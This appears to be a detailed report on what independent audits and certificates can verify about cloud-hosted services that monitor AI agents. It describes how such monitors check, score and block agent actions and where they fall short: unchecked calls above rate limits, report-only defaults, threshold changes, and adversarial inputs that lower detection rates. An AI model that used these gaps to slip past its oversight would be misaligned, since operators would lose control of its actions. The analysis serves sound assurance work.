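# Certifying cloud-hosted AI oversight services: what independent assurance can and cannot verify

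## What is a cloud-hosted AI oversight service, and what would a certificate for one claim?

A cloud-hosted AI oversight service is a product that monitors other AI systems from the servers of the company that runs it, called the vendor. Organisations that connect their chatbots and AI agents to the service are its customers. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and carries them out through software tools. The service checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions, and can block a step or pass it to a person. A certifier is an independent body that assesses the service and issues a certificate or report on it.

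The analyst Dion Hinchcliffe considered 46 vendor families and offers for Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a survey of products for governing AI in companies. He separated the controls that vendors had documented from those they had only claimed, launched or previewed, but he worked from public documents, which can't establish whether a control works. Some lawmakers now want outside audits of AI. The law firm newsletter *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (Mintz, 2026) lists Illinois's S.B. 315 as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier AI models. The requirement applies to the models, so it reaches the services that watch them only indirectly, if at all.

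### One request, from agent to log

Suppose a support agent has read an incoming email and now proposes to send a customer list to an outside address. Datadog's *AI Guard*, the documentation for a checking service from a company that sells monitoring software, describes what happens next. Before the agent's email tool runs, vendor code inside the agent sends the whole conversation to the vendor's servers, including the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The proposed email alone would not show whether sending the list is theft or exactly what the user asked for.

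A fast classifier screens the conversation first, and most evaluations end there. If the classifier flags something suspicious, a large language model assesses the conversation in more depth. Images go straight to the language model. The customer can also add its own rules, which match keywords or text patterns without using a model.

The agent's side then receives an ALLOW or a DENY with a reason, typically in under 100 milliseconds. By default, the service only reports its verdict, so the email goes out even after a DENY. A DENY stops an action only if the customer has turned on blocking.

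The vendor's code also records the checked content, the verdict and the reason. Datadog keeps indexed records for 15 days by default. An alert follows only when the records match a detection rule, such as several denials from one application in a short time. The customer's own security team sees the alert and decides how to respond.

On this route, each customer organisation may send 700 requests a minute unless it arranges for more. Above that limit the service stops evaluating, and the ready-made integrations let the agent's calls proceed unchecked. Customers who call the vendor's code themselves get an error and choose whether the agent stops. This matters for certification because a detection rate that a tester measured on evaluated calls would leave out every call above the limit.

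### Four kinds of service

AI Guard checks actions as they happen and leaves the customer to handle the alerts. Other services check at other points in the process. They fall roughly into content filters, agent gateways, after-the-fact log monitors, and managed services with human reviewers, though a single product often spans two of these categories.

A content filter scores text or images. OpenAI offers a free one that returns a yes-or-no flag, plus a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each harm category, such as violence or self-harm. Developers can request these scores in the same call that asks an OpenAI model for an answer. The filter does not classify audio. When an agent uses a tool, the filter covers the arguments the agent passes to the tool but not the tool's name or description. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions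 to block. Independent companies also sell filters. *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (Gillin, 2026) describes a startup that checks only the messages agents send out, using rules that its model extracts from the customer's policy documents. The service costs one cent per check. Depending on the rule, it supplies a rewritten message, recommends blocking the message or escalates it to a person.

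An agent gateway is a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one that intercepts each request to a tool and checks it against the customer's written policies before allowing or denying access. The gateway sits outside the agent's code, so a fault in the agent should not disable the check, provided the traffic actually passes through the gateway. Three months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced additional checks for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, which means hostile instructions in material the agent reads. In a developer's walkthrough, Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the vendor's check returns a score from 0 to 1, and the customer's policy sets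 the threshold for allowing or denying the request.

Monitoring logs after the fact is too late to stop an action, but it allows more time and context for judging it. AI companies already do this with their own internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which AI monitors review transcripts of finished work and human reviewers judge whatever the monitors flag. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, now sells similar software to other organisations. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, the product's background monitors periodically score a stretch of a coding agent's session from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of harm, including leaked credentials and disrupted infrastructure. These monitors can run on slower, more capable models than would be practical for a live check, and they can catch patterns that no single action reveals. Flagged sessions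 go to a review website and, if the customer wants, to a Slack channel. Watcher also has a live component that blocks individual actions.

In a managed service, the vendor's staff do the reviewing. Crone (2026) announced in *Expel now covers the full AI attack surface* that the security firm Expel now collects usage records and prompt text from Claude Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's assistant, and that its human operators search the prompts for signs of intent. Crone told the trade publication MSSP Alert that the operators "investigate every signal themselves" and that AI only speeds them up. On September 1, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a comparable service, due to launch later that quarter, in which analysts watch customers' AI agents around the clock.

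Some vendors of oversight services also make the AI systems they oversee. OpenAI's filter can score the output of OpenAI's own models. The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI) come with built-in reviewers that, as Apollo Research points out, run on models from the same company as the agent. Similarly, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (November 2026) presents guardrails, adversarial testing and a compliance dashboard as parts of Foundry, a platform that can also host the agents. When it does, Microsoft runs the agents, enforces the rules on them and reports whether those rules are followed. Datadog, ZeroDrift, Apollo, Expel and CrowdStrike are separate from the companies whose models they mostly monitor, but still depend on those companies to some extent. Expel, for example, sees only the Claude activity that Anthropic chooses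 to export.

### Certificates, reports and levels of assurance

The international standards body ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A vendor can therefore make certification easier by picking easier requirements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, an independent assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. A customer that audits its own vendor is therefore not certifying it. A consultant who does the work on the vendor's behalf and under its control is not certifying it either, because the vocabulary treats that work as the vendor's own activity. Every certificate has a scope, meaning the exact systems, locations, versions, claims and dates that it covers. ISO/IEC caution that even within that scope, the statement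 is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certifier is competent and impartial. It is not compulsory, and ISO adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

An attestation report is a different document from a certificate. In it an auditor gives a signed opinion on the vendor's description of its service and its controls, a control being a procedure or technical measure such as restricted access or approval of changes. SOC 2, an American framework, works this way and, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains, ends in a report with no certificate. (Remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a distant machine has loaded, shares only the word.)

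METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) shows how narrow such an opinion can be. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that is, and the report concerns the platform it uses to run the tests. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR had described the platform in line with the criteria and that its security controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. The opinion does not cover whether the controls worked in practice, the Amazon services underneath the platform, or whether METR's tests measure the right things. An auditor could write an equally favourable report on an oversight service whose monitor missed most of what it was meant to catch.

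Auditors also state how firmly they conclude. AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017, applied until December 2022), the Australian version of the international standard for this work, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then give a positive opinion. For limited assurance, they do less work, though still enough to be meaningful to the reader, accept a higher risk, and report only whether they found anything suggesting a material error. "Nothing came to our attention" is therefore a much weaker conclusion than "the claim is correct", but a sales page can easily make them look the same.

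ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier can therefore verify a detection claim such as "The monitor caught 95% of the harmful cases in the March test", but can at most validate one such as "The monitor will catch 95% of your agents' harmful actions".

### Five groups of claims

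A vendor might want five kinds of claims certified: security of the service, handling of customer data, detection performance, availability and response, and independence from the AI being watched.

Security covers who can get into the vendor's systems, how the vendor encrypts data and who approves changes. These are the topics the METR report covers, and most cloud vendors know them well.

Customer data handling matters more for an oversight service than for most suppliers because the service receives so much data. According to Apollo Research's *Security*, which covers the self-hosted version of Watcher, a recorded session contains the full conversation and every tool call with its results, so it may include source code, file contents and any secrets the agent came across. Vendors handle this data differently. Datadog states that it does not train models on customer data and that the outside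 model providers it uses retain nothing, though it processes every evaluation in the United States wherever the customer is. Gillin reports that ZeroDrift uses customers' metadata and decisions to improve its model.

Detection performance is the reason to buy the service, and it is measured by two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the service flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both depend on which cases the tester counts. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports a detection rate of 92.9% for severe failures and no blocked actions among harmless cases. Apollo made the test set, which held 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, by inserting failures of a chosen severity into real sessions. The detection rate covers cases rated 8 to 10 on a ten-point severity scale, and the false alarm rate covers cases rated 1 to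 3. Cases rated 4 to 7, where the right answer is presumably least clear, count towards neither. Apollo discloses these details, but a certificate that gave only "93%" would omit them.

Availability and response cover how quickly the service returns a verdict, what hours human reviewers work and how long they need to react. They also cover what an agent may do while the service is down or over its limit. An action that goes unchecked can have the same result for the customer as a harmful one that the service checks but fails to flag.

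A monitor can be independent of the AI it watches in two senses. The first is the ISO/IEC definition, freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. In this sense, OpenAI's filter is not independent of OpenAI's models, while Watcher is independent of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is that the monitor doesn't share the weaknesses of the model it watches, which separate ownership doesn't guarantee. Apollo Research has found that Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning, so it lets Watcher's customers mix models from different makers. By default, an OpenAI model screens actions first and a Claude model makes the final decision. Unless customers change these settings, a Claude model makes the final decision on Claude Code's actions, and an OpenAI model chooses which actions by OpenAI's Codex get a second look. A certificate that simply called Watcher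 "independent" would therefore be correct in the first sense but doubtful in the second.

### What hosting changes

An assessor can in principle copy software that a customer installs, examine it, and test the same copy again a year later. With a hosted service, outsiders can observe only the requests sent and the answers returned. An answer may include a score or a reason, but the customer cannot tell from it which version of which model produced it, or whether other customers would have got the same answer. Self-hosting does not fully solve this. Apollo Research notes that even when a customer runs Watcher on its own machines, the default graders need access to models from Anthropic and Google. Those companies decide when the models change.

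A vendor can also change a hosted service at any time, often for good reason, because attacks change too. OpenAI plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind its filter and warns that policies built on the filter's scores may need recalibration. Datadog manages its detection models itself and adds attack categories over time. Expel, according to Crone, creates or modifies more than 50 detections in an average week. Many of those changes must be small, but a three-month assessment of Expel would end some 650 changes after it began.

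Suppose a vendor runs a hosted monitor that judges 10 million agent actions a day, or roughly 7,000 a minute. It claims a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that the monitor flags 95 of every 100 harmful actions and 1 of every 100 harmless ones. These round numbers are close to what Apollo publishes for a real product. The vendor wants a certificate that states both rates. Before a certifier could start, the vendor would have to specify in writing which actions count as harmful, whose agents took them, which version of the monitor judged them and at what threshold, and what dates the claim covers.

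## How do cloud security schemes certify services that customers cannot inspect?

The vendor with the 95% monitor sells a service that runs on computers its customers can't inspect. Cloud companies have done this for years, and usually one outside auditor examines the vendor and all the customers read the result. The *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published in 2016, explains that a separate assessment for each customer would waste the vendor's time, and that customers who each asked their own questions could not compare different vendors' answers.

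An oversight vendor is likely to offer its customers a document from one of four schemes (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, C5 or CSA STAR), none of which sets a minimum detection rate.

### What each scheme examines

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the routines by which a company identifies risks, decides what to do about them, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. The company records which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. A certifier reviews the paperwork, then checks on site whether the company follows it. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter check at least once a year. It is usually a page or two long and names the company and the sites and activities in scope. A customer can conclude that the vendor manages security in an organised way, but cannot tell which controls the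 certifier tested or what problems it found. An oversight vendor could certify its head office and software development, leave its human review centre out of scope, and still advertise the certificate.

SOC 2 examines controls more directly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote its criteria, which, according to arc42, cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. METR's report, for example, covers only security.

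Processing integrity is closest to the purpose of an oversight service. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. To assess it, an auditor could check that every request received a verdict and was logged, which would expose agent actions that went unchecked because the customer had exceeded its request limit. Establishing a detection rate would be much harder, because the auditor compares the processing with the vendor's own specification, and a monitor that wrongly allows a stolen customer list through may still meet that specification.

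At the end of a SOC 2 engagement, the customer gets a long report. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) contains a statement by the vendor's management, a description of the system, the auditor's opinion, and the tests of controls and their results.

A C5 audit produces a similar report, but a government agency, BSI, writes the criteria and private auditors apply them. According to BSI's *C5 introduction*, the agency takes no part in choosing auditors and does not check their reports, so customers have to read the reports and draw their own conclusions. *BSI C5 explained*, by the German hosting company centron, notes that C5 has no seal or expiry date and that the current report is what counts. C5 also requires vendors to disclose where they process data and which government agencies can demand access to it. Such a disclosure would show a European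 customer of Datadog's AI Guard that every evaluation runs in the United States.

CSA STAR is a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that maintains its own list of cloud controls, the Cloud Controls Matrix. At Level 1, the vendor fills in a questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers. At Level 2, an independent auditor adds a check against the matrix to an ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) shows what a report from the SOC 2 version looks like. Both levels appear in the same registry, so a vendor can be listed in STAR without any outside check.

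Reutter and Fehrenbach (2025), in *BSI C5*, explain that since July 2025 German health law has required organisations that process patient data in a cloud to have a C5 report on how controls worked over a period of time. An organisation can use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead only temporarily, and only if it also compares its controls with C5's basic criteria and commits to a plan for closing the gaps, usually within 12 months.

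### From system description to opinion

C5 and SOC 2 engagements follow much the same steps, because BSI built C5 on auditing standards that accountants already used. To illustrate those steps, suppose one of the vendor's controls requires two engineers to approve every change to the monitor's threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an action.

The vendor first writes the system description. Under C5, it covers the service, the infrastructure, where data is located, how serious incidents are handled, what work is subcontracted and which duties are left to customers. SOC 2 has similar requirements. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains that the description must also disclose system incidents and the vendor's main commitments to customers. The two-engineer rule would appear in this description, in the vendor's words. BSI forbids the vendor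 to omit or distort relevant information, but does not require the description to include everything an individual customer might consider important.

Next, the vendor's management signs a statement that the controls are suitable and, if the audit covers a period of time, that they worked during that period. The auditor starts from this statement.

The vendor must then match its controls to the scheme's criteria. In C5 it has to address all the basic criteria and can add stricter ones for confidentiality or availability. If it considers a criterion inapplicable, it must explain why. Each vendor chooses its own controls to meet these common criteria. If a criterion requires changes to be approved, one vendor might use the two-engineer rule, while another might rely on a single manager and a test run. Both could receive equally favourable opinions, even though one rule is harder to get around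 than the other.

The auditor asks whether the rule would be adequate if people followed it and, in a longer engagement, whether they did follow it. Checking every change would take too long, so auditors check a sample and choose its size largely by professional judgement.

Suppose the vendor made 2,600 changes in the year, which is Expel's pace of 50 a week, and the auditor picks 25 at random. If engineers skipped the second approval for 10% of changes, the chance that all 25 have it is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%. If they skipped it for 2%, the chance rises to about 60%. If they skipped it only once, the sample would miss that change 99 times in 100. A sample of 25 can therefore reveal frequent lapses but will rarely find an isolated one. That may be good enough for office door badges, but it is less comforting for a monitor, because one bad threshold change could let harmful actions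 through for every customer at once.

If two of the 25 changes lack a second approval, the auditor records an exception. BSI wants the report to state what the vendor will do about a deficiency and by when, and whether an earlier audit had found it. If the vendor found the problem itself, the report must also explain when and how. An exception doesn't necessarily change the auditor's opinion, because the auditor may decide that another control, such as an automatic alert on threshold changes, made up for the missing approvals. A customer who reads only the opinion would then not learn that approvals were missing.

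The auditor gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance (the stronger of the two levels), on whether the description is accurate, whether the controls are suitably designed and, if the engagement covered a period, whether they were effective. An "unqualified" opinion, called "unrestricted" in some translations from German, means that the auditor had no reservation serious enough to limit the conclusion, though the auditor may still have found exceptions.

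### A date or a period

As AUASB defines it, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls that the vendor has put in place "as at a specified date". A Type 2 report adds tests of whether the controls worked over a period. In C5, that period is usually twelve months and at least six, apart from exceptional cases such as a new service.

For the two-engineer rule, a Type 1 report supports the claim that the rule existed on a particular date and would work if people followed it, though the vendor could have introduced it only the week before. A Type 2 report supports the claim that people followed the rule during the year, as far as the auditor's tests could show. BSI considers a Type 1 report suitable for a new service that needs a quick result, but says a vendor should never rely on several in a row.

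The difference between Type 1 and Type 2 attestations is easy to overlook on a sales page. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) announces an "unrestricted" attestation and adds that the auditor's report of 12 June confirms that the company fulfils the C5 criteria. The page displays "Type 1" prominently, but customers who don't know what the term means may not realise that the auditor gave no opinion on whether the controls had worked over time.

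Even a Type 2 report covering twelve months may not show an oversight customer whether the monitor became worse at detection during that time. The description must include every essential change to the vendor's controls during the period, but a new detection model approved through the usual procedure changes the product and leaves the controls the same. The auditor could find that the vendor had properly approved five successive models without checking whether the fifth caught as much as the first.

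### Suppliers outside the scope

Most cloud services run partly on other companies' services. Auditors either examine the supplier's relevant controls along with the vendor's (the inclusive method) or leave the supplier's controls out (the carve-out method). In SOC 2, the vendor's management chooses the method, according to a comparison of audit types published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

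A vendor that carves out a supplier must still describe in its report what the supplier does and what kinds of controls it expects the supplier to have, as Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains. In C5, the auditor also checks that the vendor monitors the supplier. BSI regards this as simplest when the supplier has its own C5 report for the vendor to read. The customer may therefore need a second report to learn about the supplier, and a third if that supplier has carved out its own data centre.

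METR's auditor excluded the Amazon services that METR's platform runs on, which is an ordinary carve-out of computers and storage. An oversight vendor might also carve out the company whose model makes the judgements. Datadog says its outside model providers retain no data. If it carved them out, its auditor could review how Datadog checks this, perhaps by reading the providers' contracts and audit reports, but would not examine the providers' servers.

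A model supplier's SOC 2 report might show that the supplier protects customer data well and releases new models only after approval, but it would not show how a new release changes the verdicts of another company's monitor.

### C5's new edition and the unfinished European scheme

BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* reports that it has 168 criteria, up from 121 in the 2020 edition. BSI has also divided the criteria into sub-criteria, so vendors have to match their controls to more precise requirements. Audit reports will have to show in detail which requirements the vendor met and how, how it dealt with deviations, and what part subcontractors play. For customers who want to know what an auditor examined, the more detailed reports may be more useful than the extra criteria.

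The new edition becomes compulsory for C5 audits on 1 June 2027, though vendors may use it sooner. KPMG applies that date to the period under assessment, whereas Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) applies it to the start of the audit. If a vendor's audited year ends in April 2027 but the audit begins in June, the vendor could still use the old edition under KPMG's interpretation but would need the new one under Digital Policy Alert's.

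BSI took much of the new material in C5:2026 from the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which is still a draft. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been developing EUCS to give all member states a common certificate. C5:2026 incorporates the requirements of "Substantial", the middle of the three EUCS levels. The EUCS draft already included material from C5:2020.

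A dispute over ownership and jurisdiction has held up EUCS. Governments disagree about whether a cloud certificate should cover only technical security or also protect data from foreign governments. The broader requirement would put American providers at a disadvantage. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reported that approval was removed from the agenda of an expert meeting days beforehand. In February 2026, Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* still listed the final draft as pending.

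The European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 and a Cloud and AI Development Act in June. According to its *Cybersecurity package*, it expects the two laws to deal with the political question of sovereignty and other non-technical risks, so that work on EUCS can resume. In August, Balocco (2026) reported in *Cloud sovrano, la nuova strategia Ue* that ENISA was still developing the scheme and that nobody had formally abandoned it. The Cloud and AI Development Act was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

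No oversight vendor can therefore hold an EUCS certificate today, and one that advertises itself as "EUCS-ready" is referring to a draft. If the EU adopts the scheme, it should normally replace national schemes under the current Cybersecurity Act, possibly including C5. Because the requirements overlap, vendors should at least not have to start again.

### Two failures at an audited provider

Microsoft's cloud services have been through more outside audits than most oversight vendors ever will. They hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and authorisations under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, but two serious failures were still discovered in them.

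In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key can be used to create the digital tokens that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made business and government mail accept it too. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

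The Board's account of the intrusion does not establish whether the control was out of scope, unsampled or misdescribed. The key belonged to the consumer login system, so an audit limited to business mail could have missed it. An auditor who did examine key retirement might not have sampled this overdue key. Microsoft could also have unknowingly misinformed an auditor by saying that consumer keys could not open business accounts. Scope seems the most likely weak point, but this is an inference from the fact that the attack crossed from one system into another.

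The standards may also have required too little. The Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the government update FedRAMP and its supporting frameworks, and create a process for special reviews after especially serious incidents. The new edition of C5 similarly expands its key management requirements, from two controls to 14 by KPMG's count.

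The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert rule it had written itself. The rule ran on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then sold only with a premium licence. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have been normal, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. A customer with a cheaper licence could not have run the rule, and audit reports would not have given it the log it needed.

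The second, clearer case emerged in 2025, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervise the foreign engineers' sessions.

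ProPublica then obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan stated that a screened operator provides "escorted access" whenever unscreened personnel need to get in. The plan did not mention that the unscreened personnel included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The Pentagon's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement.

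The control was in scope, and the vendor misdescribed it by omission, though nothing in the quoted passage was false. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". An outside assessor might have asked that question. Microsoft had hired the firm Kratos for its yearly assessments and told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its work determines whether companies document their controls accurately. It did not say whether Microsoft had done so here, or whether its assessors knew that the engineers might be foreign.

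Even a fuller description would not have shown whether escorts could do the job. Many had little coding experience and were watching engineers far more skilled than they were. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. An auditor who sampled 25 sessions and found an escort present at each could have reported no exceptions. The same could happen with an AI monitor, or with a human reviewer who approves agent actions without understanding them. The records would show that every action was checked, but not whether the check could have caught a harmful one.

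Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and the Pentagon later banned the practice for all its cloud vendors. The Pentagon also ordered a third-party audit of the escort programme. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the new rules require vendors to log the identities of the escort and the escorted person, their country of origin, and the commands they ran. An auditor with those logs could have spotted the missing fact without knowing to ask about it.

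### What banks must do beyond reading the report

Financial regulators in Europe accept certificates as evidence but don't let banks rely on them alone. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. When a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its regulator, and anyone the bank appoints the right to enter the vendor's premises and to inspect and audit the vendor. If one customer's inspection would affect the rights of others, the parties can agree on another way to provide the same assurance. For technically complex services, the bank must also verify that its auditors have the skills to assess them.

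Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines, a bank may use certificates for critical functions but should not rely on them alone over time. It should check that the scope covers the systems and key controls it depends on, that the report is still current and that the auditor is competent. The audit must have tested whether key controls worked in practice, which a Type 1 report does not do. The bank should also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope in future audits and keep the right to carry out its own.

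Suppose a bank uses the 95% monitor to check an agent that makes payments, and treats that check as critical. If the bank depends on the model supplier's controls, a clean SOC 2 report that carves out that supplier would not satisfy the guidelines. The bank would have to ask for a wider scope, get evidence from the supplier or send its own auditors. A retailer that buys the same service has no such rights unless it negotiates them, and a small retailer probably can't.

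That difference in bargaining power is a good reason to have shared audits. A vendor with 300 customers cannot receive 300 inspection teams, and most of those customers could not afford to send one. Even for banks, the guidelines allow several customers to pool their resources for a joint audit. Shared reports also become cheaper as a vendor adds more of them. BSI encourages vendors to combine a C5 audit with SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 work so that they can use the same evidence for several reports.

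The baseline also matters for measuring detection. If any engineer could change the monitor's threshold unnoticed, a tester's result would hold only until someone changed it. A Type 2 report that covers access and change approval makes this less likely for every customer, including those that never read it.

Certification can be affordable for customers but too expensive for vendors. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes that such an extensive process is costly and therefore mainly within reach of established companies, a problem the new edition does not solve. If an audit cost $50,000, a startup charging ZeroDrift's price of one cent per check would need five million checks to cover it. A vendor that judged 10 million actions a day at the same price would take in $50,000 in half a day.

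## What do certification schemes for AI services test today?

SOC 2 and C5 apply to all kinds of cloud services, but since 2021 several organisations have written requirements specifically for AI services. Under some of these schemes, assessors check only that the vendor has procedures for testing and improving its AI, while others also include tests of the AI itself.

Suppose a vendor sells a monitor as catching 95% of harmful actions when it actually catches 40%. An assessor who ran it on a large, realistic set of cases would notice, but one who only read the vendor's test records might not, because the vendor could have honestly measured 95% on cases that were too easy.

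### Germany's AIC4

The closest precedent is the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) from BSI, which also writes C5. AIC4 adds criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. BSI's guide to AIC4, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, lists seven areas that the criteria cover: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. Vendors can commission the same kinds of audit as under C5, which again produce a report but no certificate.

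AIC4 suits ordinary content filters well, since BSI names text processing as a typical application. It suits monitors built on large language models less well, because developers usually train those models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. BSI says that AIC4 does not explicitly focus on that method.

AIC4's criteria each add to C5. For example, C5's criterion OIS-06 requires vendors to manage risks systematically. AIC4 assumes vendors meet this criterion, and its own criterion SR-02 requires their risk management to consider attacks specific to AI. For a monitor, one such attack would be text written to make it misjudge an action. The vendor would list attacks of this kind, estimate how likely and damaging each is, and choose its safeguards. It might test the monitor on 500 disguised harmful actions, find that the detection rate drops from 95% to 70%,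 and decide that 70% is acceptable.

The vendor sets that threshold, not BSI or the auditor. AIC4 requires the vendor to analyse what could go wrong if its AI is not robust, and to guard against it. The report should then describe for customers what kind of robustness the service has, how far the vendor ensures it and what its limits are. An auditor can check that the vendor did the analysis, that the test of 500 actions took place and that the safeguards exist. The customer has to judge whether 70% is good enough. BSI warns that a service with a report isn't necessarily robust or accurate enough for a particular use, and that customers bear the remaining risk.

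A customer who reads "70% under attack, tested only in English" learns something that no C5 report would contain. But the figure's reliability depends on the quality of the vendor's test. If the monitor really catches 40% and the vendor's cases were too easy, the auditor could apply every criterion properly and never find out. BSI acknowledges that researchers have yet to settle many fundamental questions about robustness, and that how far anyone can audit it is "an open question".

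Auditors do not report AIC4 audits to BSI, so there is no official count, but some companies have taken an interest. *Explainable AI*, a guide from the customer service software maker Cognigy, has a chapter on the audit in practice. KPMG sells the audits and offers help with obtaining "AIC4 certification", although BSI says that no certification procedure exists. KPMG also says that an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, while BSI thinks vendors could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue instead.

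BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on criteria and test methods is still changing quickly. The catalogue predates ChatGPT and the agents that oversight services now monitor, so it will probably matter more as a model for other schemes than as something customers ask for.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The most widely recognised AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Like ISO/IEC 27001, which covers security, it is a standard for management routines. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, the certificate validates an organisation's AI management system. The market for these certificates is young. The audit firm Sensiba reports that the American accreditation body ANAB recognised its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024 and recognised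 Sensiba in May 2025.

The standard covers measurement, but the organisation decides what to measure. An oversight vendor might set an objective of catching 90% of the harmful cases in a monthly internal test. If one month's result is 60%, the vendor investigates, finds that a new model handles long conversations badly, and plans a correction. The certifier would be right to conclude that the management system works. The vendor could keep its certificate while its customers spent several weeks using a monitor that missed 40% of harmful actions.

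If a monitor catches 40% of what it should but its vendor believes it catches 95%, it would be even less likely to run into trouble during certification. The monthly results would look excellent, and the certifier doesn't use its own test cases. A good certifier would still question how the vendor chose its cases.

The certificate still has some value for oversight customers, because a vendor should fail if it can't say who approves a new detection model or never checks one after release. But the requirements have to be general, because a bank, a hospital or a company that sells AI-written text could hold the same certificate.

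### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, the nonprofit that runs the STAR registry, gives auditors much more specific instructions. Its AI Controls Matrix lists controls for AI services, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains how to audit them at companies that build applications on AI models, as most oversight vendors do.

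Two controls deal directly with filtering. AIS-09 requires the company to check inputs for hostile patterns and unwanted behaviour, and to filter, change or block them where necessary. AIS-10 requires the same for outputs. For AIS-09, the auditor first checks documents to confirm that the company has detailed procedures for hostile inputs, including inputs in several languages or in images. The auditor then checks the technical filters and whether the company updates them. Next, the auditor confirms that the company holds regular red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and fixes what they find. Finally, the auditor verifies that the company monitors how effective the filters are and regularly reviews the result.

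This is closer to detection than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but neither control sets a minimum rate, a number of test cases or a definition of "effective". The guidelines leave these to the auditor's professional judgement. One auditor might try 200 hostile inputs on the filter, while another might read the latest red-team report and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. Both could say they had followed the guidelines. The first auditor would probably become suspicious of the 40% monitor, while the second would depend on the vendor's red team.

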